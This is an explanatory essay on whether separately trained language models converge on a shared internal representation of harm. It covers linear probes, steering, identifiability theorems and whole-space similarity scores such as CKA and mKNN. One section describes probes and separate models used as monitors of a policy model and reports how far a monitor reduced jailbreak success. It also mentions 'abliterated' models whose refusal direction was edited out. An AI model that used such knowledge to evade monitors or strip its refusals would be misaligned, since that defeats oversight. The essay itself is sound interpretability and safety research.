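# Do independently trained models converge on the same internal representation of harm?

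## What a representation of harm is, and what it would mean to share one

Large language models are neural networks that read and write text. Developers train them to answer ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones, so a model must have some way to tell the two apart. Models from different companies start from different random numbers, learn from different but overlapping collections of text, and differ in size and layout, but they sort requests in much the same way. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know whether separately trained models arrive at the same internal concept of harm or at different ones that mostly give the same answers.

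Suppose Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size from Google, each receive two requests, "How to make a bomb" and "How to kill a Python process?" The second is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. Both models decline to help with the bomb and explain how to stop the program. Their replies match, but a reply is only the last step of a long calculation, and researchers can compare the earlier steps too.

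### Activations, directions and probes

Both models are transformers, which means stacks of layers. At each token the model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers), the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write one step as

h(layer *l*) = h(layer *l* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP is a small network that works on each token by itself. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. In Llama-3.2-1B it holds 2,048 numbers and passes through 16 layers. In Gemma-3-1B it holds 1,152 numbers and passes through 26, according to the model list that Llorente-Saguer (2026) gives in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. So nobody can simply lay one activation over the other. Equal widths would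 not help much either, because nothing in training fixes what, say, the 700th number stands for.

What researchers look for instead is a direction: a unit vector in activation space along which some property varies. A harm direction separates activations on harmful text from activations on harmless text. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations in each group and subtract:

w = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

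Here m₁ is the mean over harmful examples, m₀ is the mean over harmless ones, and dividing by the length of their difference makes w a unit vector.

Imagine a model whose activations have two numbers instead of 2,048. Three harmful requests produce (4, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Three harmless ones produce (1, −1), (2, −3) and (3, −2), with mean (2, −2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). We score a request by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in w and adding the results, so (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The other two harmful requests score 3.8 and 5.2, and the harmless ones score −0.2, −1.2 and 0.2. A small classifier like this, which reads a property from activations, is called a probe. Most probes are linear, like this one, though there are more sophisticated ways to fit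 them.

The Python question contains the word "kill", so it lands at (4, 2) and scores 4.0, above one of the harmful requests. The usual summary of such a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Eleven of the twelve harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a detector in use can't keep raising false alarms, so a stricter measure is the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of harmful items it catches when it flags only 1% of harmless ones. With four harmless items, that allows no false alarms, so the threshold has to be above 4.0 and the detector misses a third of the harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer found a similar gap at full scale in ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, which had an AUROC of 0.94 but a detection rate of 30%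 at 1% false alarms.

A probe only reads activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the direction it finds. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracting one, and observing the output. In the toy model, adding 5w = (3, 4) to the harmless average (2, −2) moves it to the harmful average (5, 2). If the later layers rely on that direction, the model should start treating a harmless request as a harmful one. Otherwise, the probe has found a real pattern in the activations that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

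### What studies mean by "harm"

In this literature, "harm" covers at least five things: harmful requests, harmful answers, toxic wording such as slurs and threats, moral wrongs, and the decision to refuse. Many moral wrongs, such as breaking a promise to a friend, involve no dangerous information or toxic wording. Refusal is a model's response to harm, but some studies use it as a stand-in for harm itself.

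In practice, harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals don't always coincide. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built a moderation tool that labels the three separately, partly because of the question about killing a Python process. A model that explains how to stop the process gives a harmless answer, and so does a model that declines to discuss violence, so a harm label on the answer cannot distinguish the two. Llama Guard 2, an earlier tool, scored 90.8 out of 100 at spotting harmful answers on their test (the F1 score, which combines how many harmful answers a tool catches with how often its flags are right). When they counted its "safe" verdicts as refusals, it scored only 64.1 at spotting refusals. OpenAI's moderation service, which returns labels for toxicity, scored 46.6 on harmful answers, which is not surprising because a recipe for poison can be written politely.

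People do not always agree on these labels either. Three annotators labelled each item in the WildGuard test set, and their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for refusal but only 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful answers. Refusal is easier to label, which may be partly why it is used as a proxy for harmfulness. It is still a proxy, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal.

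Mixing these meanings produces false agreement, because they all occur together in the popular datasets. A typical request from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, is harmful, contains alarming words and gets refused. A refusal probe trained on one model and a harmful-request probe trained on another will both score nearly perfectly at separating AdvBench requests from everyday instructions. Those scores don't show that the two models share a concept, because the probes were trained to detect different things.

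The shared property can be sillier than that. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench request ends in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset do. A classifier that looks at the final punctuation mark and nothing else separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Any pair of models able to register a full stop would "agree" about harm on that data. (Llorente-Saguer strips the punctuation before fitting anything.)

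Wang and colleagues tested this directly. Their probes in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models all exceeded 98% accuracy on data like that used in training. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests to remove the harm but keep the wording, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Accuracy on the rewritten requests, for which the correct label was "harmless", fell to between 8% and 37%. It recovered to between 83% and 100% when they paraphrased the same harmless content to break up the phrasing. The probes also raised false alarms on 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark with many questions like the one about killing a Python process. A good part of what the probes found in common across the three model families was therefore phrasing and vocabulary.

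That result is important, but it can be overread because accuracy depends on where the dividing line falls. A probe could put both the bomb and the bread on the harmful side while still scoring the bomb higher. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking instead, and tested on sources of harmful text that were not in the probe's training data. AUROC on these unseen sources was 0.93 in a Llama model and 0.96 in a Qwen model. In a Gemma model it was 0.74, and rose to 0.93 when they appended an instruction to classify the input. Something does carry over from one kind of harmful text to another, but it is unclear what. An instruction to sort inputs into "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, improved the ranking about as much as one that named the real categories, and David and Fomin expressly do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

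Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take it from Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs in the presence of dogs, and also of horses in bad light, correlation alone cannot settle whether it represents dogs or a category that includes both. The same problem arises if a model's internal state occurs for harmful requests and also for "How to make a bread". Landau and Keren were writing about the hypothesis that models converge because they all approximate one reality, and they object that similarity between two models does not establish what either of them represents. Comparing more models does not help if all of them have the same ambiguity.

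### Four senses of "the same representation"

Asking what the model does with the state can narrow the ambiguity. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels of representation in scientific usage. At the loosest level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The second level also requires the information to be useful and in a format that some later process could read, and the standard test for this is a linear probe. The strictest level requires the system to actually use the information. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding proposed similar criteria for language models in 2023, requiring that the activations carry information about the property and that the system use that information to perform its task.

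Applied to two models and to harm, these distinctions give four senses of sameness, each asking for more than the one before.

1. Readout: a probe fitted inside each model can tell harmful text from harmless text.
2. Layout: the two models place the same items near each other and the same items far apart.
3. Translation: a linear map (a matrix that turns one model's activations into the other's), fitted on neutral text, carries one model's harm direction onto the other's.
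4. Causal role: the carried direction, used to steer the second model, changes its behaviour in the way that the second model's own harm direction does.

The toy model shows how these work. Suppose a second model has the activations of the first after a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Its harm direction is then (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the first model's (0.6, 0.8). Comparing the raw numbers would therefore show no similarity between the two directions, but a probe trained on each model works equally well, and every distance between items is the same. Two neutral prompts are enough to fix the matrix that translates between the models. One is at (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, and the other is at (0, 1) in the first and (−1, 0) in the second. The resulting matrix sends (0.6, 0.8) exactly to (−0.8, 0.6), even though no harmful examples were used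 to fit it. Only steering can show whether the second model's later layers use (−0.8, 0.6).

The map must be fitted on neutral text because a map fitted on labelled harmful and harmless examples could learn only to match the labels, and the apparent shared concept would then be a product of the fitting. But neutral text may hardly vary along the harm direction, which would make the map least reliable along that direction, so a failed translation does not prove that the concepts differ.

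Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, follow the whole procedure through. They compute a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, fit the map on harmless prompts only, carry the direction into an image or video generator, and add it to the activations there:

new activation = old activation + α × carried direction

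with α setting the strength. For a test like this to say anything about harm in particular it needs a specificity control, which means repeating it with a random or unrelated vector of equal length. Push any network hard enough in any direction and its output will change.

The four senses are ordered by how much a success would establish, but success in a stronger sense does not always imply success in a weaker one. A linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so translation can succeed between models whose distances do not match. A similarity score for the whole space averages over topic, grammar and everything else, so two models could agree on all of that and still represent harm differently. Theory gives a guarantee only for a very demanding kind of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines representational similarity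 through the task of reconstructing the input, and models that are similar in that sense must be similar for every task that depends on the input. The scores that people compute in practice are looser, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that a high score need not mean that two models work alike. Matching behaviour does not imply matching representations either, since Llama and Gemma could decline the same request through different internal processes.

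### How separate is separate?

Matching representations are little evidence of convergence if one model is a copy of the other, so how independently the models were trained matters as much as how similar their representations are.

Models fine-tuned from the same base model are the least independent. A developer trains a base model on raw text, then trains it further to follow instructions, and other people modify the result. Llorente-Saguer's study covers twelve models in four families, with three variants in each: the base model, the instruction-trained version, and an "abliterated" version whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction. If all three variants of Llama share a harm direction, the later two probably inherited it from the base model. Shared ancestry is not always obvious. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, traced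 the layers of Llama 3.2-1B and 3B back to particular layers of Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta had cut down to make the smaller models. Agreement among these three models would therefore not be independent evidence of convergence.

The next case is runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten such runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of English documents. Runs like these share no weights, so any common structure has to come from the data, the architecture or the training method.

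Models from different families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are the most independent ones generally available. They come from different developers and usually differ in architecture and tokenizer. But all of them learned from large amounts of public text, and some developers train on the outputs of other companies' models. Zhu and colleagues would count a model trained on another's outputs as independent if it started from its own random weights. That definition is sensible for tracing copied weights but too broad for this question, because a model trained on another model's refusals may also have learned that model's representation of harm.

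### Policies, critics and monitors

Much of the practical interest in shared representations comes from setups where one model checks another. The policy model answers users or takes actions. A critic model scores or judges the policy's output, often during training. Critics include reward models, whose scores the policy is trained to raise, and language models that grade answers. A monitor is any model or probe that flags bad behaviour by a policy in use. WildGuard can serve as a monitor. When placed between users and a model, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) from 79.8% to 2.4%.

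A probe inside the policy can also serve as a monitor, and David and Fomin's probes are designed for this use. Such a probe reads native activations, meaning those from the run that produced the behaviour. A separate monitor like WildGuard has access only to the text, and its boundary between harmful and harmless depends on its own training.

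## Why separate training might or might not produce the same concept of harm

A monitor and a policy from different developers will share a representation of harm only if something in training pushes both towards it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument for such a push. It proposes that networks with different data, objectives and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either end up modelling the events that produced them.

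Huh and colleagues work this out for a simplified world, a sequence of discrete events that each have exactly one description in words and one in pixels. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In the best such network, multiplying the vectors for observations a and b number by number and adding the results gives, apart from a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

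which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If "poison" and "murder" each turned up in 1% of passages and together in 0.1%, the ratio inside the brackets would be 10. Since every event has one description of each kind, the ratios are the same in words as in pixels, and a text network and an image network arrive at the same layout. Something like this does happen with colours. Co-occurrence in text and co-occurrence in images gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, and both resemble human colour perception.

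Harm is further from this ideal than colour is. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that co-occurrence statistics may differ between training sets. For example, "poison" appears alongside different words in toxicology papers and in detective novels. They also note that it is unclear how far the derivation applies to language models, which learn to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues concede that models with different information need not converge. Their example is that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech"; similarly, a photograph of a bank transfer doesn't show that the transfer was fraudulent.

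### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues argue that three pressures in training push real networks toward similar representations. One is the number of tasks a model must do. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must do a thousand things than for one that must do ten. Predicting public text includes many tasks that involve harm, such as guessing the verdict at the end of a trial report, the warning on a bottle of bleach, or a friend's reply to a confession. A model that keeps track of who got hurt, and whether anyone meant it, will do better at all of these. But it could manage with separate features for injury, cruelty and illegality, and have no single direction for harm. The argument also covers only systems that do many things well, because a narrow task can have shortcuts. For example, a model can tell AdvBench requests from Alpaca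 instructions by their final punctuation. Refusal training is a much narrower task than predicting text, so the argument is stronger for what a model learns from raw text than for what safety training adds.

If there is a best possible representation, larger models are more likely to reach it, whatever their architecture. That is plausible for pretraining, where developers minimise the same kind of error on similar text. But in safety training each developer chooses its own target, so larger models may fit their own developers' rules more exactly and therefore differ from each other where those rules differ.

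The remaining pressure is towards simplicity. Many internal arrangements fit the same data, and training tends to find simple ones. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with model size. For harm, the simplest rule may be the wrong one. The probes that Wang and colleagues fitted relied largely on phrasing and vocabulary, and two models under pressure to be simple could converge on a representation of alarming words instead of harm.

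Even outside ethics, models have converged only partially so far. Alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes part of the apparent trend toward convergence to a statistical effect of model size.

### What predictions can fix

The problem can be stated more precisely using identifiability theory, a branch of statistics: if two models make exactly the same predictions, how much can they differ internally?

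At its last layer a language model has a vector h for the text so far, and an output matrix W with one row for each token it could produce next. Multiplying them gives a score for every token, Wh, and a fixed formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix A, replace h with Ah, and replace W with W times the inverse of A:

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

The two models produce the same scores, so they assign the same probabilities and have the same error on any text. No amount of data could favour one over the other. Data can therefore determine a representation at best up to a linear map.

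In the two-number toy model, suppose the row of W for the token "Sorry" is (0.6, 0.8), so that a request at (4, 3) gives it a score of 4.8. Let A double the first number. The request moves to (8, 3), the row becomes (0.3, 0.8), and the score is still 0.3 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. But the distances between requests have changed, and so has the harm direction. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages was (3, 4) and is now (6, 4), which leans towards the first axis, while the row for "Sorry" leans towards the second. To carry them over to the new coordinates, a difference of averages must be multiplied by A and a probe's weights by the inverse transpose of A. These two matrices are identical when A is a pure rotation, like the quarter turn in the earlier example.

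Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under certain conditions a linear map is the only freedom left. Suppose two models have vectors h and h′ for the same text and give every token the same probability. Then the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens, a and b, is also the same in both. Taking logarithms removes the softmax and leaves

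(w_a − w_b) · h = (w′_a − w′_b) · h′

where w_a is the row of W for token a. Collect as many such equations as h has numbers, and stack the differences into matrices L and L′. This gives Lh = L′h′, and if L is invertible, h = L⁻¹L′h′. The matrix L⁻¹L′ doesn't depend on the text, so one linear map translates everything.

The diversity condition requires the matrices to be invertible, which means that the tokens' output vectors must differ in enough independent ways. Language models meet it easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only a thousand or so numbers in h. The other conditions are harder to meet. Both models need the same tokens, the same width and identical predictions, and training would produce identical predictions only in the limit of unlimited data. The proof also covers only the last layer, so it guarantees nothing about a harm direction from a middle layer. When Roeder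 and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were more linearly alike than any of the three earlier layers they tried.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the requirement of equal width. Only the part of the representation h that affects the next-token output has to match, and the rest can vary freely. They also studied a type of probe that would suit harm well. A question such as "Is the text written in English?" is appended to a text, and the model gives some probability to "yes" and some to "no". In some models, a linear probe can recover those probabilities from the vector for the text alone. Under suitable conditions, such a probe exists either for all models with the same predictions or for none of them. The question could also be "Is this request harmful?" However, the theorem doesn't cover Llama and Gemma,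 because they have different vocabularies and make different predictions, and safety training by two developers is likely to make their predictions differ more.

### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly equal representations, even up to a linear map. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log-ratio between two sets of probabilities, which ordinary training also reduces between a model and its data.

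In this construction, texts form clusters, one for each likely next token, and each token's output vector points at its cluster. Shuffling the clusters, and moving each output vector with its cluster, keeps every text's most likely token the same but gives the clusters new neighbours. For some shuffles, no linear map restores the old arrangement. The predictions still differ slightly, because the leftover probability for each text goes to the tokens of neighbouring clusters. Longer output vectors make the model more confident and shrink the leftover. As Nielsen and colleagues raised the vectors' length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of their representations (1 for a perfect match) never rose above 0.001.

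Two models could easily learn the same refusals but represent harm differently. If both almost always begin their reply to a bomb request with "Sorry", their training error hardly depends on whether their internal representations place refused requests near medical questions or near requests for crime fiction.

Trained networks can also perform almost equally well while representing their inputs differently. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice, and trucks ended up between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. The two runs had almost the same test error (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a linear similarity of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the runs were not close in KL divergence and the classifier represented each image with only two numbers, far fewer than any language model uses. In their synthetic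 experiments, wider networks had more similar representations. Large language models may therefore have similar representations too, but equal performance isn't enough to ensure it.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small average squared difference between two models' token scores does guarantee similar representations. Unlike KL divergence, this measure gives full weight to disagreements about improbable tokens. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in scores, but only loosely. The difference is guaranteed only to be at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, where τ is a lower bound on the probability that either model gives any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

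In another experiment, image classifiers were trained to copy a teacher that recognised birds and also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities named the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes for the attributes scored barely above chance. Students that matched the teacher's raw scores kept much more of the attribute information, and one version came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the probes. By analogy, a small language model that copies a larger one's refusals could refuse all the right requests without inheriting the larger model's representation of harm.

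Convergence has more theoretical support under stronger assumptions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) analyses transducers, abstract machines whose hidden states turn a history of inputs into probabilities for what comes next. If the hidden states are unrestricted, machines with very different structures can behave identically. But if the machines are linear, or if their states hold no predictive information beyond the observed history, the smallest machines that behave almost identically map onto a common one with little error. This result supports convergence in language models only if they contain one of these two kinds of machine.

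### A concept that people argue about

One reason to expect convergence on harm in particular is that large models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, where harm is a common subject and appears in regular contexts. Murder appears with arrest, for example, cruelty with blame, and poison with warnings. Frequency seems to help. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500, and found that the models agreed more about which words are neighbours when the words were frequent. Agreement fell roughly in a straight line with 1/√frequency. Sampling error follows the same pattern (four times as many examples halve it), so the result is consistent with all the models estimating the same thing from finite data. The trend held when they used only words that are a single token in every model, or only one part of speech.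 They tested isolated words, in models of up to four billion parameters, and did not single out harm. If the finding extends to harm, models should agree more about murder than about harms that are mentioned less often, such as sanctions evasion.

Moral structure also seems to appear before any safety training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during pretraining, models learn the distinctions between kinds of moral concern found in human-labelled text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) attributes such structure to the statistics of text alone, but it covers only the OLMo family, so it can't show that models from different families share the same structure.

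People's disagreement about harm is a reason to expect models to diverge. WildGuard's annotators agreed only moderately on which requests were harmful, and the training text is full of older disputes about abortion, blasphemy and drugs. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments differed between languages, even though their reasoning mostly drew on the same ethical frameworks. But disagreement doesn't necessarily prevent convergence. To predict text well, a model has to represent that an act outrages some groups but not others, and two models could represent that dispute in the same way. Disagreement does undermine the idea of a single direction that gives one verdict on each act. If a model has such a direction, something in its training must have determined where disputed acts like blasphemy fall on it.

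Safety training could make two base models with matching representations less alike, because developers write different rules, hire different annotators and use reward models that may score the same answer differently. Training a model on the outputs of another company's model might make the two more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that models may converge partly because AI researchers share a preference for systems that reason like people. That convergence would be real, but it would depend on the researchers' shared preference and might not last.

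A model can also represent wrongness without acting on it. To continue a crime novel, it has to track that the murderer is doing wrong and still write the next murder. Training on prediction rewards a model for knowing what people call wrong, however it uses that knowledge. Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions is consistent with this. So two models could match in readout, layout and translation but differ in causal role, with the same direction leading to a refusal in one and a more convincing villain in the other.

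### What the shared direction would be about

To settle what a direction shared by two models would represent, Landau and Keren turn to theories on which a state represents, roughly, whatever its function is to track. Older versions of this view derive the function from evolutionary history, which a language model lacks, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning and a stable record of success to supply it. On Shea's account, what a state represents depends on the processes that use it, so the same direction could represent different things in two models. It represents condemnation if later layers use it to predict which acts a newspaper will condemn, but it may represent what the developer forbids if they use it to decide when to refuse.

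Others accept that models share structure but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the underlying reality Huh and colleagues describe is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. Identifiability results do not answer this objection. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that results like that of Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables behind the data. This limitation matters for harm because there is no agreed list of wrongs to check a model against.

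People consistently condemn murder in their writing, and models could all converge on that pattern whether or not the condemnation is correct. But they would then share a model of human opinion, including any parochial or mistaken views.

### What each view predicts

If shared text produces a shared concept of harm, a linear map fitted on neutral prompts should convert one model's harm direction into another's, even when the two are base models from unrelated families, such as Llama and Qwen, with no safety training. The match should improve with model size and training data, and it should be closer for common harms than for obscure ones.

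If a model's representation of harm depends mostly on its training history, models with a common ancestor should represent harm much more similarly than unrelated models do, and safety training by different developers should make their representations less similar. Similar refusal rates would be weak evidence of a shared representation, because models can make similar predictions while differing greatly in their internal geometry.

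The objection about content can be tested by checking which errors the models share. If two models share only a representation of alarming phrasing, their representations would map onto each other very well, and both models would make the same mistakes, such as classifying "How to make a bread" as harmful. Models that share a representation of harm should both classify the bread request as harmless and a politely worded recipe for poison as harmful. If recognising wrongness is separate from acting on it, a harm direction transferred to a second model could detect harm well there but change that model's refusals no more than a random vector of the same length would.

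## Whole-space similarity and what survives correction

Much of the evidence that models converge comes from scores that compare the layout of two whole activation spaces and return a single number. The spaces may differ in width, but a researcher can give both models the same prompts and measure how similar each pair of prompts is within each model. With 1,000 prompts, this produces a 1,000-by-1,000 table for each model, whatever its width, so the two tables are easy to compare.

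### Three scores on four prompts

The most popular score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Put one model's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each prompt and a column for each number in the activation, and subtract each column's mean. Do the same for the other model to get Y. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. XᵀY has large entries where a dimension of one model rises and falls with a dimension of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Subtracting the means stops two models from looking alike merely because each has a large average activation. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), an early source for the centred definition, reports that alignment without this step was a poor guide to performance.

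Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the distance d between every two prompts i and j in each model, and checks whether the two models rank those distances in the same order:

RSA = rank correlation between d_X(i, j) and d_Y(i, j), over all pairs of prompts

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is cruder. For each prompt i it lists the k closest prompts in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and counts how many appear on both lists:

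mKNN = average over all prompts i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

None of the three scores uses harm labels, and each ignores some information about the representations. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so a representation and a rotated copy of it score 1. CKA is sensitive to uneven stretching, however. If we stretch one of two equally variable dimensions tenfold, CKA between the original and the stretched version is only 0.71, although a linear map can undo the stretch exactly. RSA uses only the order of the distances between prompts, and mKNN uses only which prompts are each prompt's nearest neighbors.

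For example, suppose two models each receive four requests: how to make a bomb, make bread, kill a neighbour and kill a Python process. Each model's activations consist of two numbers, and both models use one number for the verb. Model A uses the other for harm, while model B uses it to separate technical subjects (bombs, Python) from domestic ones (bread, neighbours).

| Request | Model A (verb, harm) | Model B (verb, technical) |
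|---|---|---|
| Make a bomb | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Make bread | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Kill a neighbour | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Kill a Python process | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Every column averages zero, so the matrices need no centring. XᵀX has 4s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √32, and YᵀY is the same. The only nonzero entry in XᵀY is a 4 for the pair of verb columns, so CKA is 4²/(√32 × √32) = 16/32 = 0.5. For RSA, the most distant pairs are bomb–Python and bread–neighbour in model A, and bomb–neighbour and bread–Python in model B. All the other distances are equal, so the rank correlation is −0.5. With k = 2, each prompt has one of its two nearest neighbours in common across the models, so mKNN is 0.5.

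No linear probe could find harm in model B, where the harmful and the harmless requests both average (0, 0).

### What unrelated models would score

To judge whether 0.5 is high, we need to know what two unrelated models would score. We can estimate this by scrambling the pairing, so that model A's activation for the bomb goes with, say, model B's activation for bread. Four prompts allow 24 pairings. CKA is 1 in a third of them and 0.5 in the rest, so it averages 0.67. mKNN also averages 0.67, and RSA averages 0. The two toy models score below the random-pairing average on all three measures.

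Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić studied this problem at full scale in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found two ways that larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

One is width. Suppose X and Y are unrelated noise, each with d dimensions and a variance of 1 in every dimension. Over n prompts, each dimension of X will covary slightly with each dimension of Y by chance, and the expected square of that covariance is 1/(n − 1). Each square is negligible, but the numerator of CKA sums them over all d × d pairs of dimensions, which gives d²/(n − 1). The denominator is the product of two factors, each about √d when there are many more prompts than dimensions, so the chance level of CKA is about d/n. For a model as wide as Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 dimensions, that would be 0.1 with 20,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts the approximation breaks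 down, since CKA can't exceed 1, but the chance level is still higher than with 20,000. Gröger and colleagues proved, for a simple model of partly shared signals, that raw CKA tends to 1 as width grows and the number of prompts stays fixed, however weak the true similarity is.

The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 prompts, it is about 1%. The chance level of RSA stayed near zero in their simulations.

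The other cause of inflation is depth. Since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B have 16 × 26 = 416 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models have 6,400. With more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance. This effect is modest by itself, because the upper bound on the excess grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so it is about a fifth higher for 6,400 pairs than for 416. But deeper models are usually wider too, and then the best match is chosen from scores that width has already raised.

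Shuffling corrects for both. Gröger and colleagues scrambled the order of the inputs for one model, using the same scramble in all of its layers, recomputed the whole grid of layer pairs, and took the best match again. They repeated this several hundred times and noted the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scrambled results exceeded. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. An observed best match of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect match stays at 1. The scrambled data keep the models' widths, depths and typical activations, so whatever similarity those produce on their own goes into the threshold.

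They then repeated the comparison behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of models (12 language models, each paired with 17 vision models). Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. With debiased CKA, which excludes each prompt's similarity to itself, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. With mKNN using ten neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

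After correction, all 204 pairs of image and text models still scored above the shuffled baseline on both CKA and mKNN, so the two kinds of model do have something in common. The evidence that they become more alike as they improve mostly disappeared, surviving only for neighbours. Even then, the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were, since a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours found no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues call their narrower claim, that models converge on which items are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

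### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. mKNN is local and uses only which items are neighbors, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The difference in their results could therefore come from local versus global scope, or from using neighbor identities versus similarity values.

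To separate these, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all items into one network. For 1,024 items, it has 1,023 links. If the items fall into two clusters, each item's neighbour list may include only items from its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this score generally rose with model size, as mKNN did, and the two scores ranked the model pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968).

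They then made both scores stricter by giving each shared link a weight,

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ is now a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold in the calibration. With τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for only 0.39. At that setting the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At τ = 0.01 they kept about 6% each. Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter formula gives lower scores to any pair of models that isn't identical. The more informative result is that the trend with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank. Only at the strictest settings did near and far come apart: at τ = 0.0001, 90% of the pairs still beat chance on the neighbour score and 40% on the tree score.

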